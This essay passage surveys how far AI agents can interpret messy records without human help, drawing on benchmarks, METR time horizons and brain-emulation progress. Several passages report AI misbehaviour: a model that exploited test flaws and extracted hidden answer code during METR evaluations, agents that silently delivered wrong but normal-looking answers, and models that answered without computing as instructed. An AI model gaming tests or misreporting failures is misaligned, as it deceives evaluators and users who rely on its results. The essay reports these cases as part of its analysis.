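None of the rules in step 4 produces a good answer, because the documents don't really contradict each other. Mrs. Clarke was on warfarin, the hospital switched her to apixaban, and the pharmacy then seems to have filled an old repeat prescription for warfarin. She may now be taking both drugs, which could cause dangerous bleeding. The nurse needs to know that the hospital prescribed apixaban, that Mrs. Clarke has collected warfarin since, and that someone should phone her today. None of this can be recorded by a program that stores a single value under "current drug".

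Mistakes also carry forward. If a program gets each of the five steps right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

### Hand-written rules

For decades, programmers tried to do this work with hand-written rules. A rule for finding a patient's age might look for a number followed by "years old". It would miss "67F" and "in her late sixties", and it would return the husband's age from "her husband, 70 years old, drove her in". A programmer can add a rule for each of these cases, but the next hospital may write its notes differently. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* describes such systems as expensive to develop and maintain, and hard to move even between departments of the same hospital.

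Processing text in a new language takes extra work. The software that Seinen and colleagues used needed Dutch medical vocabularies and Dutch rules for recognizing whether a phrase was negated, when something happened, and whether the phrase was about the patient or someone else. Other people had annotated text by hand so that researchers could check those rules.

Rules also fail where a person would use general knowledge. Steiner and Bizer describe a program that read an album length of "2000" as minutes, which would make the album more than 33 hours long. The figure was probably in seconds. Another program compared the names of fields and failed to identify "imprint" in a music database as the record label. Amazon's order boxes, which Levy and Murnane described, avoided these problems by having customers structure the data themselves.

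So when programs depended on hand-written rules, it was correct to say that computers needed people to make sense of unstructured data.

### Learning from labels

Machine learning replaced many of the rules with labeled examples. The best-known collection is ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009. It grew to more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories, and workers hired online checked which category the photographs belonged in. If three people each spent two seconds on every photograph, the checking would take about 23,000 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work for one person.

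Researchers used part of ImageNet for an annual contest, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Each program got five guesses per picture. In 2012, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed the right category with all five guesses about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. The network learned to recognize objects from the training photographs, without hand-written rules for features such as a dog's ear.

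However, a network trained this way learned only what the labels covered. The label "chair", for example, doesn't indicate whether the chair would hold your weight. In *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), an interview from two years after that contest, Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, agreed that programs could find a cup or a dog in a picture. But he thought questions such as "What if I sit down on that?" were far beyond them.

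By this stage, the claim about unstructured data needed a small change. Machines could learn to interpret such data, but only after people had labeled a lot of it for them, and each new task needed new labels. People who can label photographs of dogs are fairly easy to find, but labeling a hospital's notes takes people with medical training, whose time is expensive. It was still reasonable to doubt that machines would ever do without this help.

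### Predicting the next word

Self-supervised learning replaces the labels with hidden parts of the data itself, such as the next word of a text. (Language models actually predict tokens, which can be pieces of words.) For each prediction, the training algorithm computes a number called the loss:

loss = −log p(next word | preceding words)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next, the vertical bar means "given", and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p gets smaller.

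Suppose the training text contains "Because of her penicillin allergy, the doctor prescribed clarithromycin." A network that has learned only which antibiotics are popular will favor amoxicillin and might give clarithromycin a probability of 5%. Its loss on that word is −log 0.05, or about 3.00. A network that has also learned that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, and what an allergy implies, can shift probability to other antibiotics. If it gives clarithromycin 40%, the loss drops to −log 0.40, or about 0.92. Training reduces the average loss over all the training text, now often trillions of words.

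This is why predicting text pushes a model to learn facts and relations. Information about which words are common helps it a little and grammar helps it more, but it could avoid many of its remaining errors only by using information about the subject. It could in principle memorize the sentence about clarithromycin instead, but people can write far more sentences about allergies than any network could store. The relation between penicillin and amoxicillin helps it predict all of them, including ones that nobody has written yet.

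This pressure has limits. A fact that appears only once in the training text barely changes the average loss, so the model may never learn it, and one clinic's private abbreviations may not appear at all. Learning a popular falsehood can also lower the loss, because the model is trained to predict what people write, whether or not it is true.

People wrote the text, so the model still depends on human work. But they wrote it for other people to read, and nobody had to label the drug names afterwards.

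The same model can then attempt every step in Mrs. Clarke's case, because a user can phrase each step as a question in ordinary language. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026) describes systems that prompt a language model to decide directly whether two records concern the same thing. Steiner and Bizer gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tables whose columns had names like "Attribute_1" and asked it to match them to meaningful fields. A program that compared column names could not have done this. GPT-5.2 had to infer what each column was from the values alone, and it distinguished companies' assets from their revenue by the size of the numbers.

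### Pictures and sound

Before a neural network can process text, a program converts each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them in a large model. Pictures and sound can go into the same network if a program converts them into lists of the same length.

The program can cut a picture into squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a square contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The program multiplies these by a grid of weights, set during training, to get a list of numbers as long as the one for a token. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 14 × 14 = 196 squares, so the network receives it much as it would a passage of 196 tokens. The network also needs each square's position, or it couldn't distinguish a picture from a scrambled version.

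For sound, a program can take a short slice of the recording every hundredth of a second and measure how loud it is in, say, 80 bands of pitch. One second of speech becomes 100 lists of 80 numbers, and further weights then convert the lists to the right length.

This gets pictures and sound into the network, but it doesn't connect them to words. At first, the numbers for a photograph of a dog are unrelated to the numbers for the word "dog". Developers often connect them by collecting pictures from the web with their captions, then training a network to predict the caption or to pick the right one from many. The people who wrote the captions in effect labeled the pictures, though most didn't intend to. Captions can also contain much more than a category. For example, "Grandad's chair finally gave way" is somewhat relevant to Jordan's question about sitting down.

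### A city that is not near a river

Jordan's example of a hard language problem was the question "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" He didn't expect Google to return anything useful for it in 2014, and said the search engine handled the word "not" badly.

Fortune (2019) explains that Google had been treating searches as a "mixed bag" of keywords, ignoring their order and small words such as prepositions. Such a program would treat Jordan's question mainly as "city", "California" and "river", so it may well return pages about cities on rivers. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* gives a similar example, a search about parking on a hill with no curb. The search engine ignored "no" and returned results about hills with curbs.

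Google improved this in 2019 by adding BERT, a language model it had trained to fill in hidden words. BERT uses a mechanism called attention, as nearly all current language models do. In each layer, the network calculates how much every other word should count towards the meaning of a given word, then mixes information from those words into that word's list of numbers, so the numbers for "near" can change when "not" comes before it. Nobody had to write a rule for this, because a network that ignored "not" would predict badly. What people write after "the drug did not work" is very different from what they write after "the drug worked".

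Attention helps with "not", but unless a web page already contains the answer to Jordan's question, someone has to work it out by going through California's cities from the largest down and removing those near a river. Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose all have rivers, but San Francisco doesn't. Fresno, Sacramento and Long Beach are also near rivers. The next city, Oakland, isn't, so it is the answer. A current language model can write out these steps before answering, and each intermediate result becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next words. It can also use a search tool to check the populations and the map. Some ambiguity remains for both people and machines, because much of the Los Angeles River is a concrete channel, and anyone who doesn't count it as a river will get San Francisco instead.

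Jordan told Gomes that progress on such questions would depend on how much data a subject had, how many labels researchers had, and how much they could pay people to write down what they knew. Even with a billion dollars, he would have started with a limited subject such as geography. He called the rate of progress "an empirical question" and expected systems to move gradually from narrow subjects to broader ones. But people had already written down an enormous amount of what they knew for other reasons, and self-supervised learning let researchers train one model on nearly all subjects at once.

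## What "without human help" means, and how much help remains

Even with self-supervised learning, people do a good deal for a language model besides writing its training text. Six kinds of help come up in arguments about whether machines can manage alone, and people depend on all six themselves:

| Kind of help | What people do for a machine | What people do for each other |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Write the text and take the pictures | Write books, talk to children |
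| Labels | Attach the right answer to an example | Tell a toddler which animal is the dog |
| Ratings | Score outputs, so that training favors the better ones | Mark essays |
| Instructions | Say what they want done | Brief a new employee |
| Selection | Keep the best of several outputs | Choose photographs for an exhibition |
| Checking | Find and correct mistakes | Audit accounts, review papers |

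If training material counts as help, people need help too, like the organist who learned everything from other people's music. If instructions count, even an excellent accountant needs help, because the client has to say what they want to know. In this sense, it's true that computers can't make sense of data without people, but the claim isn't interesting because it also applies to accountants.

The claim would be better if "without human help" meant without a person supplying the interpretation. When a nurse asks which blood thinner Mrs. Clarke is taking, she leaves all the interpreting to the machine. If she adds that Peggy is short for Margaret and that collecting a drug is different from being on it, she has done much of the interpreting herself. Hints like these can fairly count as human help, as can labeling the particular records, picking the right answer out of ten, or repairing the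 result. The machine's general training and an ordinary request should not count.

Whether checking a machine's work counts as help is harder to say. We consider doctors able to prescribe even though pharmacists check their prescriptions. It seems fairest to compare how often a check changes the machine's answer with how often the same check would change a person's.

### Checks that replace raters

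Automatic checks probably helped models learn to write proofs, and they can also replace many labels and ratings in other work. Suppose developers want a model to answer questions about spreadsheets. They write a question whose answer they know, and the model attempts it 16 times. A program compares each final answer with the known one. If four match, the training algorithm raises the probability of the text in those four attempts and lowers it for the other twelve. Nobody has to read the attempts or write out a good solution.

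Somebody has to build the check, though. Mathematicians can use Lean for one proof after another, but office work usually needs a new check for each task. Each task in *KramaBench*, a test of data analysis, took three people (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025). The first reproduced a finding from a published study and wrote a solution, the second tried to solve the task independently, and the third compared the two. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), a test of computer use, is based on more than 67,000 human annotations, or roughly 24 for each of its about 2,800 subgoals.

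Those checks are for testing models, but checks for training need the same care, because a model trained against a faulty check learns to exploit the fault. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A checker that looks only at the points along the way can accept a driving route.

Models do some of this work too. For OSWorld 2.0, a coding agent drafted the first version of each task's tests. But when the researchers had a language model propose whole tasks, the files were unrealistic and the steps were barely related, so trained people designed about 90% of the final set. Still, people who write a check before training are educating the machine rather than interpreting anybody's records for it, and a fair version of the claim has to allow that.

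### Whole tasks over messy files

KramaBench comes close to testing the fair version. It has 104 tasks that draw on about 1,700 files from six fields, including archaeology, law and wildfire prevention. One task asks how often bacteria exceeded the limit at a particular beach in the summer of 2016, with missing values filled in from other years. The machine has to find the right files and work out that an "M" in a column means "missing". Another task asks how many beaches stayed safe for swimming over two decades, but the column of beach names also contains sampling locations. The machine gets the question and the files, and nobody corrects it along the way.

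Nine data-science practitioners who worked under the same conditions scored 76.75%. The best system in the original tests, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 55.83%. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reported 82% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81% for GPT-6 Astra.

The best machines now score above the human baseline, but I wouldn't conclude much from the difference, which is about five tasks. The practitioners' scores also varied a lot by field, from 58% in archaeology to 100% in biomedicine.

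Memorization is a bigger worry, because Lai and colleagues built the tasks from published studies that may have been in a model's training data. To address this, they also made disguised versions with invented place names and altered numbers. A correct analysis would still work on these, but the system that had scored 55.83% fell to 12.77%. Until someone tests the newest models on disguised files, it is hard to tell how much of their 82% comes from analyzing the data.

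Other tests use different material, and the scores vary enormously:

| Test | Material | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | 84 long financial documents | 150 | 92% (May 2026) |
| KramaBench | Files from six fields | 104 | 82% (October 2026) |
| DataClaw | Noisy company tables and policy texts | 492 | 72% (October 2026) |
| FDABench, multiple choice | A database, documents and the web | 320 | 70% (October 2026) |
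| HybridDeepResearch | A database with no description, and the web | 380 | 69% (October 2026) |
| FDABench, reports | A database, documents and the web | 218 | 60% (October 2026) |
| Data Agent Benchmark | 17 datasets in four database systems | 104 | 57% (March 2026) |
| OfficeQA Pro | 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins | 133 | 34.1%, average of leading agents (March 2026) |

The October scores are the best that Sourati and colleagues found among seven models. The FinanceBench score comes from *AgenticRAG* (2026), in which a small model, GPT-5-mini, searched the documents itself. It scored 94% when the researchers gave it the right pages, so having to search lowered its score very little. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) introduced the Data Agent Benchmark, which requires finding facts buried in text and linking records whose identifiers don't match neatly.

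Databricks' *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) has the lowest score in the table. Its questions require exact figures from nearly a century of bulletins, and the models got under 5% right from memory. Agents did about a sixth better when a Databricks program first converted the pages into structured form, which suggests that reading old tables was part of the difficulty. Questions about workplace archives, which *AGORA* (2026) tests, are also hard, and the best of eight models scored 59.4%.

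Scores from the spring are probably out of date. GPT-5.4, one of the models Databricks tested, got 37% on KramaBench in the same experiment where Astra got 81%. Much of the improvement seems to come from looking at the data. GPT-5.4 answered 24% of Sourati and colleagues' tasks without opening any files, and GPT-5.5 did so on 54%, although the instructions told them to compute their answers. When agents did look, their mistakes were mostly choosing the wrong slice of the data or misreading a document, and rarely arithmetic.

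Machines do better on single steps, such as deciding whether two records concern the same person. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) compares language models with the matching program used by OpenSanctions, a database of people and companies under sanctions. The existing program scored 91.33 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches found. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 94.05 without seeing any labeled examples. About one in ten of the matches it reported was still wrong, and an error like that could lead a bank to freeze the wrong person's account.

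These results refute the claim that people must label or interpret messy records before machines can turn them into answers. They don't refute the weaker claim that machines can't yet do this reliably enough for people to stop checking.

### An afternoon at the computer

Many office jobs also involve clicking through websites, filling in forms and handling whatever arrives by email. Several developers report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, an older test of such work, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). But a typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes.

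OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through email and a bank account. It also has to notice a new email that changes the task and ask the user about an inconsistency that the files can't resolve. Two people completed each task before the researchers accepted it, so the tasks are feasible, though this doesn't give a human success rate.

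The checker tests about 27 points per task. Full completion requires all of them to pass, while the partial score is the average share that pass, according to Epoch AI. At launch in June 2026, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It could operate the software well enough. Agents failed because they lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They used under 7% of their budget to find and fix their own mistakes.

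Scores have risen since. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5 as fully completing 31.43% of tasks in a run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark. Meta reports 32.0% for its Muse Spark 1.3. Anthropic reports 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but it changed some tasks and the grading, so that figure isn't comparable. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation. If these self-reported figures are right, the best agents are faster than a person and finish perhaps a third of the tasks.

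### Why small errors add up

Errors compound over a long task, as they did over the five steps in Mrs. Clarke's case. If errors are independent and any error ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰) and 50 steps about 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions on OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Under the same assumptions, an agent that gets each action right 98% of the time would complete a task of that length about once in 600 attempts.

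Agents do far better than that, partly because they can recover from mistakes. An agent that clicks the wrong button can notice and go back. Suppose it checks every step, catches 90% of its errors, and redoes the step each time it catches one. Only about 0.2% of steps then end in an uncaught error, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to about 90%. Checking can therefore improve reliability more than switching to a much better model.

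This depends on the check catching the agent's errors. Sourati and colleagues tried an arrangement in which a planner divided the work among specialist agents and a verifier reviewed the results, with the same language model in every role. For the strongest models, the verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers. A check that caught only 13% of errors at each step would raise the chance of completing 50 steps from 36% to 41%. The 87% may exaggerate the problem if it leaves out errors that the verifier caught and the agents then fixed. Overall, the arrangement lowered the strongest models' accuracy by five percentage points.

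The verifier probably does badly because its errors aren't independent of the worker's. A model that takes "picked up her repeat warfarin" to mean that Mrs. Clarke should be on warfarin will probably read it the same way the second time. Asking the model again has the same weakness. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts independent, this would mean a 91% chance of success per attempt, and a majority vote among three attempts would raise it to about 98%. But if the model always gets the same 62.5% of questions right and the rest wrong, voting doesn't help. The actual benefit of voting is presumably somewhere between these two cases.

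Clustered errors can also make checking easier. If the checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0 were independent, an agent that passed 54.8% of them would pass all 27 in a task less than once in ten million attempts. The agent completed one task in five, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. A person who could tell which tasks those were would have much less to check.

Agents often fail without giving any sign of it. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which a data agent scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent delivered a normal-looking answer without reporting a failure. For instance, one agent was asked to put two top-five lists side by side, but it paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

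Yan and colleagues built a system that checks an agent's work with simple rules rather than a model's opinion. If an agent searches for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects the search and shows the agent the real values. On the same 1,054 tasks, this system made 289 silent errors and the other agent made 405. With its checks turned off, the system made 377. The system hardly reduced the most common kind of error, choosing the wrong data, because no simple rule can determine which data the user meant.

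### How long an agent can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable. It estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of software tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The model may finish much sooner than a human would, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for 12 hours.

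*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her forecasts looked much too conservative.

Work that goes wrong half the time needs supervision, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Real tasks vary in difficulty for reasons other than length, so the true figures can be even shorter.

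METR's measurements are also becoming less precise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that METR often had to guess how long people would take on those, and that the best models now complete nearly everything in it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

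Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

Tidy software tasks also may not resemble real jobs. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic scoring favor clear-cut work, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam is right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks is weak evidence of performance on messy ones, though his argument relies on figures the companies chose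 to release.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies probably give their agents more freedom than anyone else does, but their own figures still show a lot of human help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that people intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The figure excludes failed tasks, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks alone.

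Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so the percentage could easily be too high, though a rise that steep is hard to explain by rating errors alone. People supervise the work Claude leads, so leading it still falls short of doing it without help.

METR examined Anthropic's progress more closely between August and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from using AI. In informal polls, employees estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

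Outsiders can't fully check any of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful before publication. It could also edit METR's (2026) summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had to approve METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the study's account of how people work with the models is plausible, partly because it is less flattering than the polls. Anthropic's researchers told METR they used the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions still played a small part, though there were signs that this would soon change.

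## The argument from the brain's complexity

AI agents might stop needing supervision in a few years or in a few hundred. People who expect it to take centuries usually argue from the brain:

1. The brain is enormously complex.
2. At the present pace, scientists will need centuries to understand it or copy it.
3. Nobody can build a machine with human-level ability without that understanding or that copy.
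4. Therefore human-level AI is centuries away.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Understanding a brain means being able to explain how it does what it does. In principle, people could copy one without that explanation, by reproducing its parts and connections well enough that the copy does the same things. Other arguments that human-level AI is centuries away start from estimates of the brain's computing power or from Robin Hanson's survey of AI researchers.

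### Who said centuries

Kenneth Miller's 2015 New York Times article is about uploading a person's mind, not about AI. In a passage reprinted in Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), he writes that nobody has a realistic estimate of how long it will take to map every connection in a brain the size of ours (its connectome), and adds, "My wild guess: centuries." That guess covers only one step towards uploading. The Brain Preservation Foundation quotes him conceding that uploading is possible "in the very far future".

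Uploading is also a harder goal than AI. The Freethought Blogs post agrees with Miller and adds that any two people's brains are about equally complex but differ in all their details, so a copy with the wrong details would be somebody else. A machine that can do accounts doesn't need to resemble any particular person's brain. The same post accepts that people might someday build something as complicated as a brain.

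Michael Jordan told Gomes in 2014 that neuroscience would need "decades or even hundreds of years to understand the deep principles". His estimate starts at decades and concerns neuroscience rather than AI. He inferred that engineers could not yet use an understanding of the brain to guide the design of intelligent systems, which is a reason for them to work without that understanding.

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves came closest to making the whole argument. Their 2011 essay answered the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to overtake human intelligence by 2045, an event he calls the singularity. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their claim that nobody can write the necessary software without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They thought a "complexity brake" would slow progress towards that understanding, because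 scientists who look deeper into a natural system usually need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the essay's argument in steps. Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045. They dismissed the last because AI research seemed far from success and was not improving exponentially. They made this judgment a year before Krizhevsky's network won the ImageNet contest. AI Impacts objects that "slow" and "far" are too vague to show that something won't happen by a particular date. Allen and Greaves expected the singularity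 to be "a very long time coming" and thought that people at the end of this century would still be wondering whether it was near, but they didn't say it was centuries away.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen didn't appear to have read his book. More substantively, he argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than it looks because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome contains about 50 million bytes of information after compression, far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns and leave the rest to learning.

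Even a short set of genetic instructions can be very hard to work out from the finished brain, so Kurzweil's point doesn't show that neuroscientists will understand the brain soon. The genome also depends on the chemistry of living cells to carry out its instructions. But his point does weaken the argument that the brain's complexity puts human-level AI centuries away. Building an intelligent machine requires only a system that can learn, whereas uploading a person would require everything that person's brain has learned.

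None of these writers said that human-level AI was centuries away. Miller and Jordan support premise 2, though with large uncertainties, and Allen and Greaves support premise 3.

### From 1,700 synapses to half a billion

To map a brain's connections, researchers preserve the tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes (proofreading). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress in this mapping. The table combines its figures with those in the online version, *Research Report* (2025).

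| Animal | Neurons in the animal | Largest detailed map | What the map contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | The whole nervous system | About 6,200 synapses |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain | About 50 million synapses |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | 1 cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | About 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
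| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | 1 cubic millimeter, about a millionth of the brain | About 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104 |

When Miller made his guess, the best map of mammalian brain tissue had 1,700 synapses. The 2025 mouse map has about 300,000 times as many. By Miller's figures, a human brain has at least 300,000 times as many synapses as the mouse map. On a logarithmic scale, neuroscientists covered about half the distance from the earlier map to a whole human brain in ten years.

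They may not cover the other half by 2035. Software detected the mouse synapses automatically, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The cost also grows with the number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion.

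Miller might have arrived at centuries by assuming that the equipment and the budget stay the same. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that 20 electron microscopes could photograph a mouse brain in about five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would require 2,000 to 2,800 times as much storage as a mouse brain. If imaging time increases in proportion, 20 microscopes would need at least 10,000 years, but 20,000 microscopes could finish in 10 to 14 years. Proofreading used to be the larger obstacle. The Wellcome Trust expected it to cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse brain, compared with $200 million to $300 million for the images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, better software has since made the two costs comparable.

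They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The "present pace" in premise 2 is the pace of a tiny field, and could change a great deal if a government spent as much on brain emulation as on a space program.

### What a map leaves out

A wiring map shows which neurons connect to which, but not what happens when one of them fires. Miller explains that the strength of a synapse changes over thousandths of a second and over years, in ways that differ from synapse to synapse. He compares representing that strength with one fixed number to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports. Each synapse contains over 1,000 kinds of protein, and electron microscopes reveal very little about them.

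Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't go where the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, which is about as many as the worm has neurons.

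Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording from living brains, but no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, and around 1% of a mouse's. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls a complete understanding of what each neuron is doing at any given time "currently impossible". Maps should keep improving faster than recordings, because dead tissue can be imaged for years.

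One way around this is to record and map the same brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then mapped the tissue that contained them. With enough paired recordings and maps, scientists might learn to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, and make the same predictions for brains they can't record.

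The Brain Preservation Foundation's main reply to Miller is that a copy may not need all this detail. Brains are noisy and have a lot of redundancy, so they are unlikely to depend on the state of individual molecules. If some detail does turn out to matter, modelers can add it. The Foundation compares emulating a human brain to a moon shot, since it would be large, expensive and take decades. The Foundation exists to promote brain preservation, so it has an incentive to be optimistic, but its point about noise is reasonable. A person's mind survives sleep, fever and coffee, all of which change the brain's chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues, who have studied the question in more depth, say that nobody yet knows which details are necessary.

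The neuroscientist Christof Koch made a calculation that seems to support Miller. According to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, he estimated that working through the possible interactions among 2 million neurons in the visual cortex would take about 10 million years if computers kept improving as fast as they had been. But Koch also noted that engineers build electronic circuits out of modules, and that brains may have a similar structure. Modules greatly reduce the number of combinations to check. A system of 100 parts has about 10^30 possible combinations. If the parts come in ten groups of ten, and the groups affect each other only as wholes, there are ten times 1,024 combinations within the groups and 1,024 among them, or 11,264 in all. Real brains aren't divided so neatly, but researchers still don't have to check every combination.

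### Simulations, and Markram's ten years

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them by the same internal causes as the original. A language model trained on your diary would be a simulation of you. If you asked it about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up.

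The best evidence for premise 2 is how hard it has been to emulate the worm. Scientists published its wiring map in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from the channels in its cell membranes to its behavior. Its virtual worm can crawl but can't yet learn or do most of the other things real worms do, and the modelers had to borrow many numbers from other species because few people had measured them in worms. A later model called BAAIWorm connects the simulated nervous system, body and surroundings, and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. Since 40 years of work haven't produced a complete emulation of the worm's 300 neurons, emulating the 86 billion in a human brain could easily take centuries.

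But most of those 40 years passed before researchers had the right tools. They first controlled the worm's neurons with light in 2005, and they are only now collecting recordings that cover much of its nervous system. Work on the fruit fly has gone faster. Scientists completed a map of an adult fly's brain in 2024, and whole-brain models have already correctly predicted which neurons respond during feeding and grooming.

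Simulations of mammal brains are larger, but they are weaker evidence. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports that in 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex at rest. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called it "only the first step" in GEN's *Brain simulation*. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex in enough detail to set every connection correctly, so a simulation like this mainly shows that a computer can do the calculations.

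Optimists have been badly wrong too. In July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. He later helped start the Human Brain Project, which received hundreds of millions of euros in European funding. In 2015, his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, less than a two-millionth of the number in a human brain. The Human Brain Project produced useful maps and software, but it ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain.

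Researchers now give longer estimates. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published by the Allen Institute in May 2026, reports that scientists think they could emulate a fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years, and that a human brain is "likely a few decades away". People who work on emulation have reason to sound hopeful, as Markram did, so I would treat a few decades as the optimistic end of the range. But an estimate of centuries is no better supported. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is often skeptical about AI, replied to Miller in 2015 that a forecast has to weigh the brain's complexity against the speed of progress. He expected brain uploads "within a century or two at most".

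### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

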